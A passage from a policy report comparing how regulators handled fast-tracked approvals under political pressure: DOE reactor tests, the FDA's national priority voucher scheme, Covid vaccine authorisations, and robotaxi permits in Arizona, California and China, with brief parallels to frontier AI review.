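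NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had also rewritten its internal safety orders for the programme, cutting hundreds of pages, and had shared the new versions with the companies but not the public. The new orders loosened requirements for security and groundwater protection, and raised the radiation dose a worker must receive to trigger an accident investigation. Some of the deleted pages may have been useless for small reactors, but the department did not let outsiders comment before removing them.

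The department also has a financial interest in the industry's success. The administration plans to lend $17.5 billion to support ten large reactors, according to Patteson (2026) in *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline*. Those reactors will still need licences from the NRC, which is separate from the lender.

#### What safety officials have said

That separation has weakened since the order. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner whose term had years to run, and Hanson protested that the president had no legal cause. Two of the remaining commissioners, Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano, told senators in September that they could lose their jobs if they made decisions the administration disliked. Their statements are unusually direct evidence because commissioners vote on licences, but both are Democrats and had reason to criticise the White House.

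The next test will come when a company wants to sell electricity from a reactor design the Energy Department has already tried out. Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to create a fast route for such designs and to concentrate on risks the earlier tests did not cover. In July 2025 Politico reported that a representative of Trump's government efficiency team had told NRC officials to expect to "rubber stamp" these reactors. The fast route will mostly avoid duplicated work if the commission's reviewers can still demand a test at full power. Otherwise, the department that set the July deadline will in effect have made the safety decision.

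## What happens when faster drug review is offered as a prize?

The record of the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher is roughly that reviewers come under pressure to hurry but can still refuse a drug. Since June 2025, the program has promised selected drugs a decision in one to two months. The agency delayed some of these drugs and refused one. According to people involved, it also shortened a standard check for the drug company Eli Lilly, which had just agreed to cut its prices. This is the closest current scheme to what worries people about AI, the use of deployment approvals as rewards.

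### What earns a voucher

When the FDA announced the scheme, it named four priorities: health crises, innovative cures, unmet health needs and more domestic manufacturing. It added affordability in October 2025, when it awarded the first nine vouchers. In November Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, said the latest vouchers went to products whose company "has agreed to increase affordability, domesticate manufacturing" or address an unmet need. His remark comes close to describing a trade of faster review for company commitments. The consumer group Public Citizen quotes it in *The Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026), which calls for an end to the scheme.

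CSPI (2026), another consumer group that opposes the vouchers, points out that the FDA already had programmes for the medical priorities. The economic priorities were new. The FDA has said that it has no legal power to control drug prices.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process*, by the former FDA official Grail Sipes, reports that Makary valued a voucher at more than $100 million because the company can start selling its drug much earlier. The FDA ordinarily aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application, or within six for a drug that may improve on existing treatments for a serious disease.

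Congress created an earlier prize of this kind in 2007. A company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease receives a voucher for faster review of a different product. *Priority without progress*, a study of all 14 vouchers awarded for such drugs up to 2024, found that FDA approval came a median of 8.7 years after the drug's first approval or first use in an affected country. The prize mostly rewarded companies for seeking FDA approval of drugs that already existed. A voucher for domestic manufacturing could fail in the same way, by rewarding a factory that the company would have built anyway.

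### Who chooses and who decides

The scheme's staff manual, FDA's *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), and the slides in FDA's *The Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026) set out the procedure as it stood early that year:

1. A company applies, or FDA staff nominate a drug.
2. The deputy chief medical officer, who works in the commissioner's office, picks the winners after hearing from senior officials and reviewers. The manual does not require any ranking of the candidates.
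3. Reviewers take 14–21 days to check that the application is complete and 30–60 days to review it. They can ask the deputy chief medical officer for more time.
4. The reviewers present their recommendation to a council of senior officials. The council votes on whether the balance of benefits and risks is favourable, uncertain, unfavourable or impossible to determine.
5. The director of the FDA centre responsible for the drug adds a written recommendation. The head of the relevant office or division then normally signs the decision, though managers higher up may overrule it.

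The commissioner chairs the council but does not vote on whether a drug deserves approval, and the council's advice is not binding. The FDA says a voucher affects only the speed of a decision.

Even on paper, though, the deputy chief medical officer has conflicting roles. The same official chooses the winning drugs, votes on them in the council and decides whether reviewers may have more time. Reviewers who want another month must therefore ask the person who promised the company a fast answer.

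The FDA's early practice seems to have been looser than its manual, which appeared in January 2026, after the agency had already chosen 18 of the eventual 22 drugs. Perrone (2026) interviewed seven current or recently departed FDA staff for the Associated Press article *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*. People familiar with the process said that a committee of senior leaders voted on approvals and that staff reviewers had no vote. According to the slides, dated two weeks later, experts nominated by the reviewers do have a vote. Either the agency improved the procedure after the criticism, or its slides described the scheme more favorably than its staff did.

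The way drugs were selected also changed. Makary had said that career staff would nominate them, and some early choices came from reviewers, who deliberately picked drugs they could check quickly. Later, senior officials increasingly made the choices and telephoned companies that had not applied. Some reviewers learned from GlaxoSmithKline that the FDA's chief medical officer had offered the company a voucher.

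### The winners and the pricing deals

By 20 May 2026 the FDA had approved seven of the 22 drugs. CSPI compiled the dates and the reasons that the agency gave in public:

| Drug | Use | Stated reason for the voucher | Days from voucher to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bizengri | Bile duct cancer | None found | 3 |
| Augmentin XR | Bacterial infections | Domestic manufacturing | 54 |
| Tecvayli combination | Multiple myeloma | None found | 80 |
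| Hernexeos | Lung cancer | None found | 112 |
| Wegovy, higher dose | Obesity | Affordability, domestic manufacturing, unmet need | 133 |
| Foundayo | Obesity | Affordability, domestic manufacturing, unmet need | 146 |
| Otarmeni | Genetic hearing loss | Affordability | 189 |

The average was 102 days, but that is counted from when the company receives the voucher, which may be long before it finishes its application. Bizengri's voucher came three days before the drug's approval, so it can hardly have affected the review.

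CSPI could not find a stated reason for 13 of the 22 awards. Seven of the other nine drugs won their vouchers at least partly for affordability or domestic manufacturing. Economic aims were therefore central to the scheme, at least in the cases the FDA explained.

Ten of the 22 drugs belong to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. This overlap is limited evidence of political influence, because the largest drug companies are both the ones a president wants price cuts from and the ones with the most drugs ready for review. The timing of some awards is stronger evidence. When the White House announced that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk would cut the prices of their obesity drugs, FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for both companies before Trump's news conference, according to several people involved. In April 2026 Trump ordered the agency to give vouchers to suitable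 psychedelic drugs, and it announced three such vouchers six days later.

These cases show that the White House influenced who got the prize. The evidence is mixed on whether it also influenced what reviewers decided afterwards.

### A shortened check for Eli Lilly

The most troubling account concerns Foundayo, Lilly's obesity pill. For more than 30 years, the FDA has taken up to 60 days to check that an application is complete before starting its review. According to two people involved, Lilly first expected approval within two months, which left no time for this check, and asked the FDA to finish the check in one week. The company and the agency settled on two weeks.

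One person told Perrone that key data on the pill's chemistry seemed to be missing. When reviewers pointed out the gaps, a senior official reportedly told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. A spokesman for the health department declined to discuss Lilly's application but said reviewers can "adjust timelines as needed".

The claim about missing data comes from a single anonymous source, and the reviewers may have received the data before they approved the pill on 1 April. There is better evidence for the shorter check. A few weeks after the Associated Press reported it, the FDA's slides listed 14–21 days as the target for every voucher drug, close to the period that one company had bargained for.

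The rushed reviews were riskier because about a fifth of the drug centre's staff had left within a year. CSPI also cites a news report that the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on one voucher drug, bitopertin, and still asked for more time. Drugs without a voucher may have waited longer as a result, though nobody has published figures.

### The drug the FDA refused

On 13 February 2026, the FDA rejected bitopertin, a drug from the small company Disc Medicine for a rare disease that makes sunlight painful. Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher* reports that the agency accepted that the 75-patient main trial had met its goal. But the trial measured a chemical in the blood, and the agency was not convinced that a change in it would help patients. According to Disc Medicine (2026), the FDA wanted to see the results of a larger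 trial before approving the drug.

This refusal is the best evidence that reviewers kept some power. They rejected the drug for an ordinary scientific reason, even though the agency's leaders had publicly named it a national priority. The decision took four months, so the promised deadline did not force a decision. BioSpace's *Disc’s FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner’s Vouchers* objects that the agency already knew about the weakness when it awarded the voucher. That is a fair criticism of how officials chose the drugs, but it counts in favour of the review.

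Disc Medicine was also easy to refuse, because its voucher was not part of a pricing deal and no minister had claimed credit for a factory. If the prize weakens scrutiny most where the government has the most to lose, refusing one of Lilly's drugs would have been stronger evidence that scrutiny had held up.

### The fight over Tzield

Sanofi's drug Tzield delays the loss of the body's own insulin in type 1 diabetes. The company wanted approval to sell it for children aged eight and older who had recently developed the full disease. In January Reuters reported that the FDA had delayed the review. Close Concerns' *FDA delays priority review of Sanofi’s Tzield (teplizumab) for stage 3 T1D* reports that the agency's internal documents mentioned the death of a patient who had taken the drug but did not establish that the drug caused it.

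The FDA then missed its target date of 21 April. BioSpace's *Sanofi wins type 1 diabetes nod for Tzield* cites reporting by the news site STAT that reviewers favoured approval but that Tracy Beth Høeg, the political appointee then running the drug centre, thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Sanofi asked to leave the voucher scheme. Høeg lost her job in May, and on 12 June the FDA granted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence of benefit while trials continue.

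According to BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg’s role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026), her successor, Michael Davis, then wrote a memo in which he found that she had repeatedly overruled career scientists and failed to document her evidence. He also criticised the voucher process for giving political appointees the power to do this.

Here a political appointee was stricter than the scientists, and the company with the voucher wanted to give it back. This does not fit the simple model in which a reward lowers the approval threshold and political pressure always favours approval. Høeg may have been right about the risks, but the case still damaged independent safety review, because outsiders could not tell whether a decision for or against approval rested on evidence.

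Makary's departure suggests that resisting an approval can put an official's job at risk. He resigned in May, after reports that Trump planned to fire him. His reluctance to approve fruit-flavoured vaping products had reportedly angered the president, according to Fierce Biotech's *Makary’s FDA reforms ‘continue to move forward’ despite leadership turmoil*.

### Is the scheme legal?

Congress wrote the FDA's other fast routes into law, but it never voted on the voucher scheme, which the agency runs under its general authority to carry out the drug laws. Two senior officials were uncomfortable with that and declined to sign approvals under the scheme. One was George Tidmarsh, who headed the drug centre in 2025. The other was Sara Brenner, the agency's second-in-command, who declined after looking into the legal implications, although she had defended the vouchers at their launch as not compromising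 safety.

Dan Troy, the FDA's chief lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Perrone that the law gives the commissioner wide discretion to reorganise reviews. That is a reasonable defence of the speed and the council, but it is harder to use it to justify awarding faster reviews on the basis of prices and factories. Paul Kim, a former FDA lawyer, argues in Inside Health Policy's *Makary's new voucher program lacks legal authority, expert alleges* that no statute lets the agency award a faster review in return for assurances about price.

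Sipes thinks a court might be less patient than in the past, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A company could sue if a rival won a voucher and it did not. In February 2026 Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, called the scheme illegal in a letter to Makary (BioCentury's *Rep. Auchincloss challenges legality of commissioner’s national priority voucher program* (2026)). No court is publicly known to have ruled on the question, and drug companies have good reason to avoid suing the agency that will decide on their next product. In their formal comments, industry groups asked for more transparency and a plan to turn the pilot into a full programme (RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*).

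By November 2026 the scheme had stalled, though no court had stopped it. McGovern reports that the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, some at least eight months sooner than usual, and that nine were still pending. Nobody had received a new voucher since Makary left. The council no longer met, and career scientists had taken back control of the timetables. The health department maintains that the pilot continues and that the agency is using comments from a public hearing in June to refine it.

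A revival would probably need a new commissioner who wants one. Gardner's *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (2026) reports that the White House withdrew its nominee on 18 November and that the next candidate will face a Congress under Democratic control. pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026) mentions speculation that Democrats will investigate the vouchers together with the pricing deals. Companies that counted on a quick review were relying on a promise made by announcement.

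### What older studies of deadlines found

It is too early to know whether the voucher drugs are less safe. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a serious safety problem, such as a withdrawal or a new warning, and the first one typically emerged more than four years after approval. The oldest voucher approval is a year old. Several of the other voucher approvals cover new doses or uses of drugs that doctors already knew well, so they should carry less risk than a completely new drug.

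Research on earlier deadlines gives some idea of what to expect. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency promised to finish most reviews by a set date. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals then bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Because withdrawals are rare, the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, and the data were consistent with anything from 1.3 to 28 times the odds.

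FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study had put some drugs in the wrong group and that their own analysis found no significant difference. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data but stood by their conclusion.

Later tests mostly support these findings. A larger 2012 analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. Downing's team, working separately, found that drugs approved close to a deadline had about 1.9 times the rate of safety problems. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied informal deadlines in several countries. They found that approvals surged in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and that the drugs approved in those surges caused more hospitalisations and deaths. This result is persuasive because the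 calendar has nothing to do with how dangerous a drug is.

Fast review by itself appears much less harmful than a deadline. Grabowski and Wang (2008) found no significant link between faster reviews and serious side effects after controlling for how novel a drug was and whether it went on sale first in the United States. In Downing's data, drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety problems as the rest. Reviewers probably finish quickly when the evidence is clear and run up against the deadline when it is not, so some of the extra risk of approvals made just before the deadline may come from the drugs themselves.

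Delays in approving useful drugs also harm patients. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews under the 1992 law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by bringing useful drugs to patients sooner. They estimated that unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

Both consumer groups cite another study, by Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim (2017), but they quote different figures from it. The FDA changed the safety information on drugs from its existing fast routes 38% more often than on other drugs. The second figure, 48%, covers only the most serious changes, which are boxed warnings and advice on who should never take the drug. These routes are for serious diseases, where companies often test drugs on fewer patients, so neither figure measures the effect of quick review alone.

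#### Much shorter reviews

All these studies concern reviews of roughly six months or more. Carpenter worried about the last two months before a deadline, a period as long as an entire voucher review. If reviewers make mistakes because they run out of time, a target of one to two months should lead to more mistakes on every drug that needs careful thought.

How the drugs are chosen matters as much as the length of the review. Quick reviews went well in the past partly because reviewers moved quickly only on easy cases. The first vouchers kept some of that protection because staff picked drugs they could check quickly. Once political priorities determined the choice, a difficult drug could get the same short review target as an easy one, as bitopertin did.

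A flexible target for review time is safer than a fixed one. The FDA let several voucher reviews run over, which it could not have done if drugs were approved automatically when time ran out. Even so, Peter Stein, the former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

The 30-day window for US frontier AI models is about as short as the voucher target, and AI reviewers have no equivalent of a large clinical trial to rely on. Because the AI scheme is voluntary, developers can also refuse to give them more time.

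### Paying for vaccines without buying their approval

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is the best example of a government giving an industry enormous support while its regulator kept a standard the president disliked. The programme began in May 2020 and spent more than $10 billion on several competing vaccines, paying for trials and for factories to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Moderna received about $2.5 billion for development and 100 million doses. Pfizer paid for its own trials but had a $1.95 billion order that depended on the FDA permitting the vaccine.

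The government therefore wanted approvals at least as much as it has ever wanted a cheaper obesity drug. Trump had also promised that a vaccine would arrive around the time of the 3 November election. But the part of the government that provided the money did not make the approval decision. Peter Marks, who headed the FDA's vaccine centre and had helped conceive Warp Speed, left the programme in its first weeks and returned to regulating full time.

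In the autumn the FDA drafted guidance that would require companies seeking emergency authorisation to follow at least half the participants in their large trials for at least two months after the final dose. The agency chose this period because most side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. A company that followed the rule would almost certainly not get authorisation before the election.

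The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA published the two-month requirement anyway, in briefing papers for its outside advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day. Trump called the rules "just another political hit job" on Twitter.

Pfizer applied on 20 November, once it had the two months of data, and the FDA authorised its vaccine 21 days later, on 11 December. That was faster than the voucher scheme's target. The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine a week after Pfizer's. It could review Pfizer's application this quickly because its reviewers had followed the trials for months and had a trial of more than 40,000 people to judge. Its advisers also debated the evidence in public before they voted. An emergency authorisation has a lower legal standard than full approval, which Pfizer's vaccine received the following August.

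Warp Speed's money kept factories producing doses during the two months, so the review did not delay production. Because the government had backed several vaccines, it could also do without some of them. It had promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion, yet that company's vaccine never went on sale in the United States.

The FDA was still vulnerable to political pressure despite this separation. In March 2020 it authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 on very weak evidence, after Trump praised it, and it withdrew the authorisation in June. On 11 December the White House chief of staff reportedly told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise Pfizer's vaccine that day or resign, though Hahn disputed this account. By then a threat could change little, because the trial results were public and the FDA's advisers had voted in favour the day before.

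Vaccine makers also helped. In September the chief executives of nine companies had publicly promised to apply only after large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and worked. They had a commercial reason to want a strict regulator, since few people would take a vaccine they thought politicians had rushed. A company whose customers can't judge its product may value a credible approval more than a fast one.

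By mid-November more than 1,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19, and an earlier authorisation would have protected some people sooner, though the first doses were scarce. The two months of data also did not show that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines occasionally cause inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. Doctors discovered this only in 2021, through monitoring after launch, because even trials of tens of thousands of people are too small to detect so rare an effect reliably.

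### Russia's early approval of Sputnik V

On 11 August 2020, Russia's health ministry registered Sputnik V, which let doctors use the vaccine after trials in just 76 people. The association that represents clinical trial companies in Russia had asked the ministry to wait for the large trial, which started only in September.

The institute that developed Sputnik V belonged to the health ministry, so the ministry controlled both the vaccine and its approval. The state's investment fund paid for production and sold the vaccine abroad. President Vladimir Putin himself announced the registration as a world first, and nobody involved at any of these stages had a job that depended on finding faults in the vaccine.

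The vaccine apparently worked. In February 2021 *The Lancet* published interim results from about 20,000 people, which put its efficacy at 91.6%, although some outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data. The ministry had still taken a risk, because it could not have known in August that the vaccine would work. Most experimental vaccines fail, and a harmful one could have reached many people before the large trial revealed the harm.

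The early registration gained Russia little. Neither the World Health Organization nor the EU's medicines agency ever approved Sputnik V, partly because of manufacturing problems and missing data. In a poll that the independent Levada Center published in March 2021, 62% of Russians said they were unwilling to take it.

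## What happened when governments competed to host driverless cars?

Governments made it easy for companies to start, and mostly reacted quickly once a failure became public. Arizona advertised that it required no permits to attract Uber's test cars from California, and 15 months later one of those cars killed a pedestrian. California required two permits, yet it let the robotaxi company Cruise expand across San Francisco less than two months before a Cruise car dragged a woman along a street. In both states, officials had demanded little evidence of safety beforehand. But light rules have not made every service dangerous. The best data, from the robotaxi company Waymo, suggest that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do.

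### Arizona's invitation to Uber

In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco, with a human operator at the wheel but without the testing permit that California required. Uber refused to apply for one, so the state cancelled the registrations of its 16 cars. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the company "with open arms and wide open roads" and contrasted his state with California's bureaucracy, WGBH (2018) reported two days after the fatal crash.

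The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) described the absence of special permits as part of the state's appeal. Self-driving cars needed only the same registration as any other vehicle. Governor Ducey had also created an oversight committee with a dual mandate to give developers "the most supportive environment possible while also promoting public safety".

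Arizona competed for driverless cars by letting any developer operate them without a permit. Uber promised to expand its pilot there, but there is no public sign of a formal deal over jobs or investment.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, explained the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

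The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and its own system relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. The operator was looking at her phone, as she had done 23 times in the previous three minutes. Uber had also removed the second person who used to ride in its test cars, and it rarely checked the camera footage of its operators.

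The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight".

A 2015 Arizona order required only that someone, inside or outside the car, could direct it if necessary. A new order, signed 17 days before the crash, required developers to send a written statement if their cars had nobody inside, but the department had no process for checking it. Uber's cars always carried an operator, so the company never had to submit anything.

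It is less clear that a permit would have saved Herzberg. California had reviewed Uber and given it a testing permit in March 2017, a year before the crash. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, had no guidance at the time. The NTSB acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied which state rules work. Its argument for a permit is still reasonable, because an official who had to ask how Uber kept a lone operator attentive might have found that the company had no good answer. When Pennsylvania later introduced a voluntary application, all six companies that applied had to supply more information before the state approved them.

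Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but left the rules alone. In November 2019 other developers could still test in Arizona as Uber had. The main change was a new institute, led by people from commerce, transport and universities, to research automated driving and advise on policy.

### California's two permits

In California, a company needs permits from two agencies to run a driverless taxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates ride-hailing, decides whether the company may carry paying passengers in it.

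In December 2022 Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, asked the CPUC to let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city objected and asked for a slower expansion that kept the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours. Between late May and the end of December, emergency callers had reported 92 cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly, most of them Cruise's, and cars had blocked a fire department vehicle and run over a fire hose. By August 2023 the fire department had reported 55 incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Massive expansion of driverless robotaxis approved for San Francisco* (2023). In its presentation to the commission, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the City and County of San Francisco argued that the cars were not ready to scale up.

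On 10 August the commission approved the expansion by three votes to one. CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded Service* (2023) gives the reasons:

- A decision from 2020 had set no minimum safety performance for these permits, and the commission's staff thought that the city was trying to reopen it.
- The DMV had already approved the area and hours, so the commission would neither change them nor limit the number of cars.
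- The city's incident reports were "anecdotes", and its comparison with human drivers extrapolated from about 790,000 miles of driving.
- Cruise had reported five collisions under its existing permit, none of which injured anyone.

The commission was right that 790,000 miles is too few for a reliable crash rate, but that was also a reason not to approve an unlimited expansion. Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted in favour, conceded in a CPUC press release (2023) that "we do not yet have the data to judge" driverless cars against human drivers. The dissenting commissioner, Genevieve Shiroma, drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of data and wanted the companies to explain the incidents before any approval.

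Reynolds had previously been Cruise's top lawyer, which looks bad but doesn't explain the other two votes in favour. The commission also had reasons to approve the expansion that had little to do with industry. Several organisations for blind and disabled people supported it, as did the chambers of commerce, and Cruise is not known to have promised the state anything in return. The main weakness was that the commission's criteria set no standard that Cruise could fail.

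### What Cruise left out

Eight days after the vote, following a collision with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. Then, on 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

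The day after the crash, Cruise reported it to the California DMV, the CPUC and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The DMV's suspension order (2023), the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describe what Cruise told each agency.

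| Agency | What Cruise told it on 3 October | When it got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Showed a video that ended when the car first stopped | 13 October, after another agency had mentioned the dragging |
| CPUC | Said by phone that the car had stopped immediately | 19 October, eight days after learning from the DMV that a longer video existed |
| NHTSA | Left the dragging out of its summary and its written report | 3 October, but Cruise never corrected the report |

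A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive. It found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials over a bad internet connection and hoped they would see what had happened without being told. Cruise paid for that investigation, but the federal account also mentions technical trouble with the video. Neither account explains why the written report left out the dragging.

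On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the car's behaviour and the missing information. Under the CPUC's rules, this automatically suspended Cruise's right to carry passengers. The fines were small by comparison. Cruise paid the CPUC $112,500, which was the maximum, according to Claims Journal (2024). It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million federal penalty (Transport Topics, *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*). General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

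Before the crash, having two permitting agencies weakened the review. The commission relied on the DMV's judgement of the cars, and Reynolds told the August meeting that safety was the DMV's concern. San Francisco had asked the commission to make the cars meet safety requirements before any expansion, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023).

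Dividing authority between agencies helped after the crash. Cruise had to give a consistent account to several agencies, and because they talked to each other, both state bodies discovered the missing footage. Laffont and Martimort's theory of separated regulators predicts a similar benefit, since no single agency controls all the information. The DMV could also stop the service without asking the commission to admit that it had been wrong in August. This arrangement protected against a company that withheld facts, but it would protect less against a governor who wanted the cars on the road, because the governor appoints both the commissioners and the DMV's director.

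#### Waymo's freeway ban

California's DMV has remained willing to restrict Waymo, the market leader, in its home state. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones. It then recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered another construction closure. Six days later the DMV barred Waymo from all freeways in the state, calling its operations there an imminent hazard to public safety (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Nobody was hurt. The public did not hear of the order until almost a week after it took effect, and the repair after the May failures was evidently insufficient, but the agency acted before anyone died.

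### China's permits and its carmaking cities

In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both approves new car models and promotes the car industry, while local governments open their roads to automated driving. In November 2023, MIIT and three other ministries created a national pilot for cars that drive themselves in set conditions, including "Level 3" cars, whose human driver must take over when the car signals. A carmaker applies together with a company that will operate the cars, and the host city's government must agree before the application goes to the province and the ministries. As with China's AI model filing, local officials pass applications on and the national government decides.

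Many of the cities own or support carmakers, so they are not neutral. Beijing's government owns BAIC, and Hefei rescued the electric car company NIO with a 7 billion yuan investment in 2020. The Beijing development area that subsidises purchases of filed AI models also contains the capital's automated driving zone.

#### After the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui, killing three students. According to Xiaomi, its driver-assistance system had been steering at 116 km/h and warned of an obstacle only a few seconds before the impact. The system was Level 2, which requires the driver to watch the road constantly, so the pilot did not cover it. Carmakers in a price war had nevertheless been advertising such systems as "smart driving".

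Within three weeks MIIT called in about 60 companies and told them to stop using exaggerated terms in advertisements and to stop testing unfinished features on customers. In September it proposed a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems. Contrary to a simple version of the dual-mandate worry, the ministry responsible for the industry's growth also tightened its rules, and it had a reason to do so because crashes that frighten buyers hurt growth.

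The first Level 3 permits came in December 2025, two years after the pilot began. One let Changan cars drive themselves in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the other covered BAIC cars in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Both applied only to named roads and to cars run by ride-hailing companies linked to the carmakers.

The central government owns Changan and the Beijing city government owns BAIC, but this is weak evidence of favouritism. State-owned companies held six of the nine places in the pilot, so picking two at random would have produced two state-owned winners about 42% of the time. The narrow conditions on the approvals also suggest that regulators were being cautious more than rewarding the companies.

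#### The Wuhan standstill

Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, runs its largest driverless taxi service in Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of its cars reportedly stopped in traffic, some on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on the company. Some emergency call buttons failed, according to Electronic Times' *Wuhan's Robotaxi Standstill* (2026), and other vehicles rear-ended stopped cars. Police reported no injuries.

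iFeng's *A Hundred Days Since Apollo Go Stalled in Wuhan* (2026) traces the failure to lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered the cars' safety routine of stopping where they were. That routine is sensible for one faulty car on a quiet street. It becomes dangerous when a whole fleet does it at once on main roads, and a permit based on testing cars individually could easily miss this. Waymo's cars had stalled in a similar way during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

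Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day, and China froze robotaxi permits for several months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that permits had resumed. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reported a new test licence in Shenzhen for Momenta, a different company from the one whose cars had failed. Unlike Arizona, which had punished one company and kept its rules, China held up the whole industry and worked on new rules. By June a draft national standard required cars to handle lost communications safely on their own.

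Baidu's cars returned to parts of suburban Wuhan in August. City officials had promised to publish the results of their investigation, but when FintecDaily's *Users Find Apollo Go Cars Available in Parts of Wuhan* (2026) appeared in September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the repairs. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the city let the service restart because Baidu had solved the problem or because Wuhan wanted it back.

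### Looser federal rules in the United States

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so NHTSA does not approve new models before sale. The main permission it grants for deployment is an exemption, which a company needs if its vehicle can't meet a standard, for instance because it has no steering wheel or mirrors. NHTSA also monitors crashes and can order recalls.

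In April 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new framework for automated vehicles, saying the country was "in a race with China to out-innovate". The framework extended an exemption scheme for demonstrations, previously open only to imported vehicles, to American ones. In August 2025 Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, became the first to benefit. The exemption let Zoox demonstrate its vehicle, which has no manual controls, but not run an unlimited commercial fleet. At the same time NHTSA closed an investigation into whether Zoox had been entitled to certify the vehicle. The older route for commercial use allows 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer, and NHTSA promised to decide on those requests in months instead of years. Members of Congress have proposed raising the limit to 90,000 or more.

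The framework also loosened crash reporting. Since June 2025 companies have had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a crash involving a Level 2 system just because a vehicle needed towing. One-day reports were often incomplete, so the longer deadline is defensible. Dropping a category of crash is harder to justify, because any later fall in reports could come from the new rule instead of safer cars.

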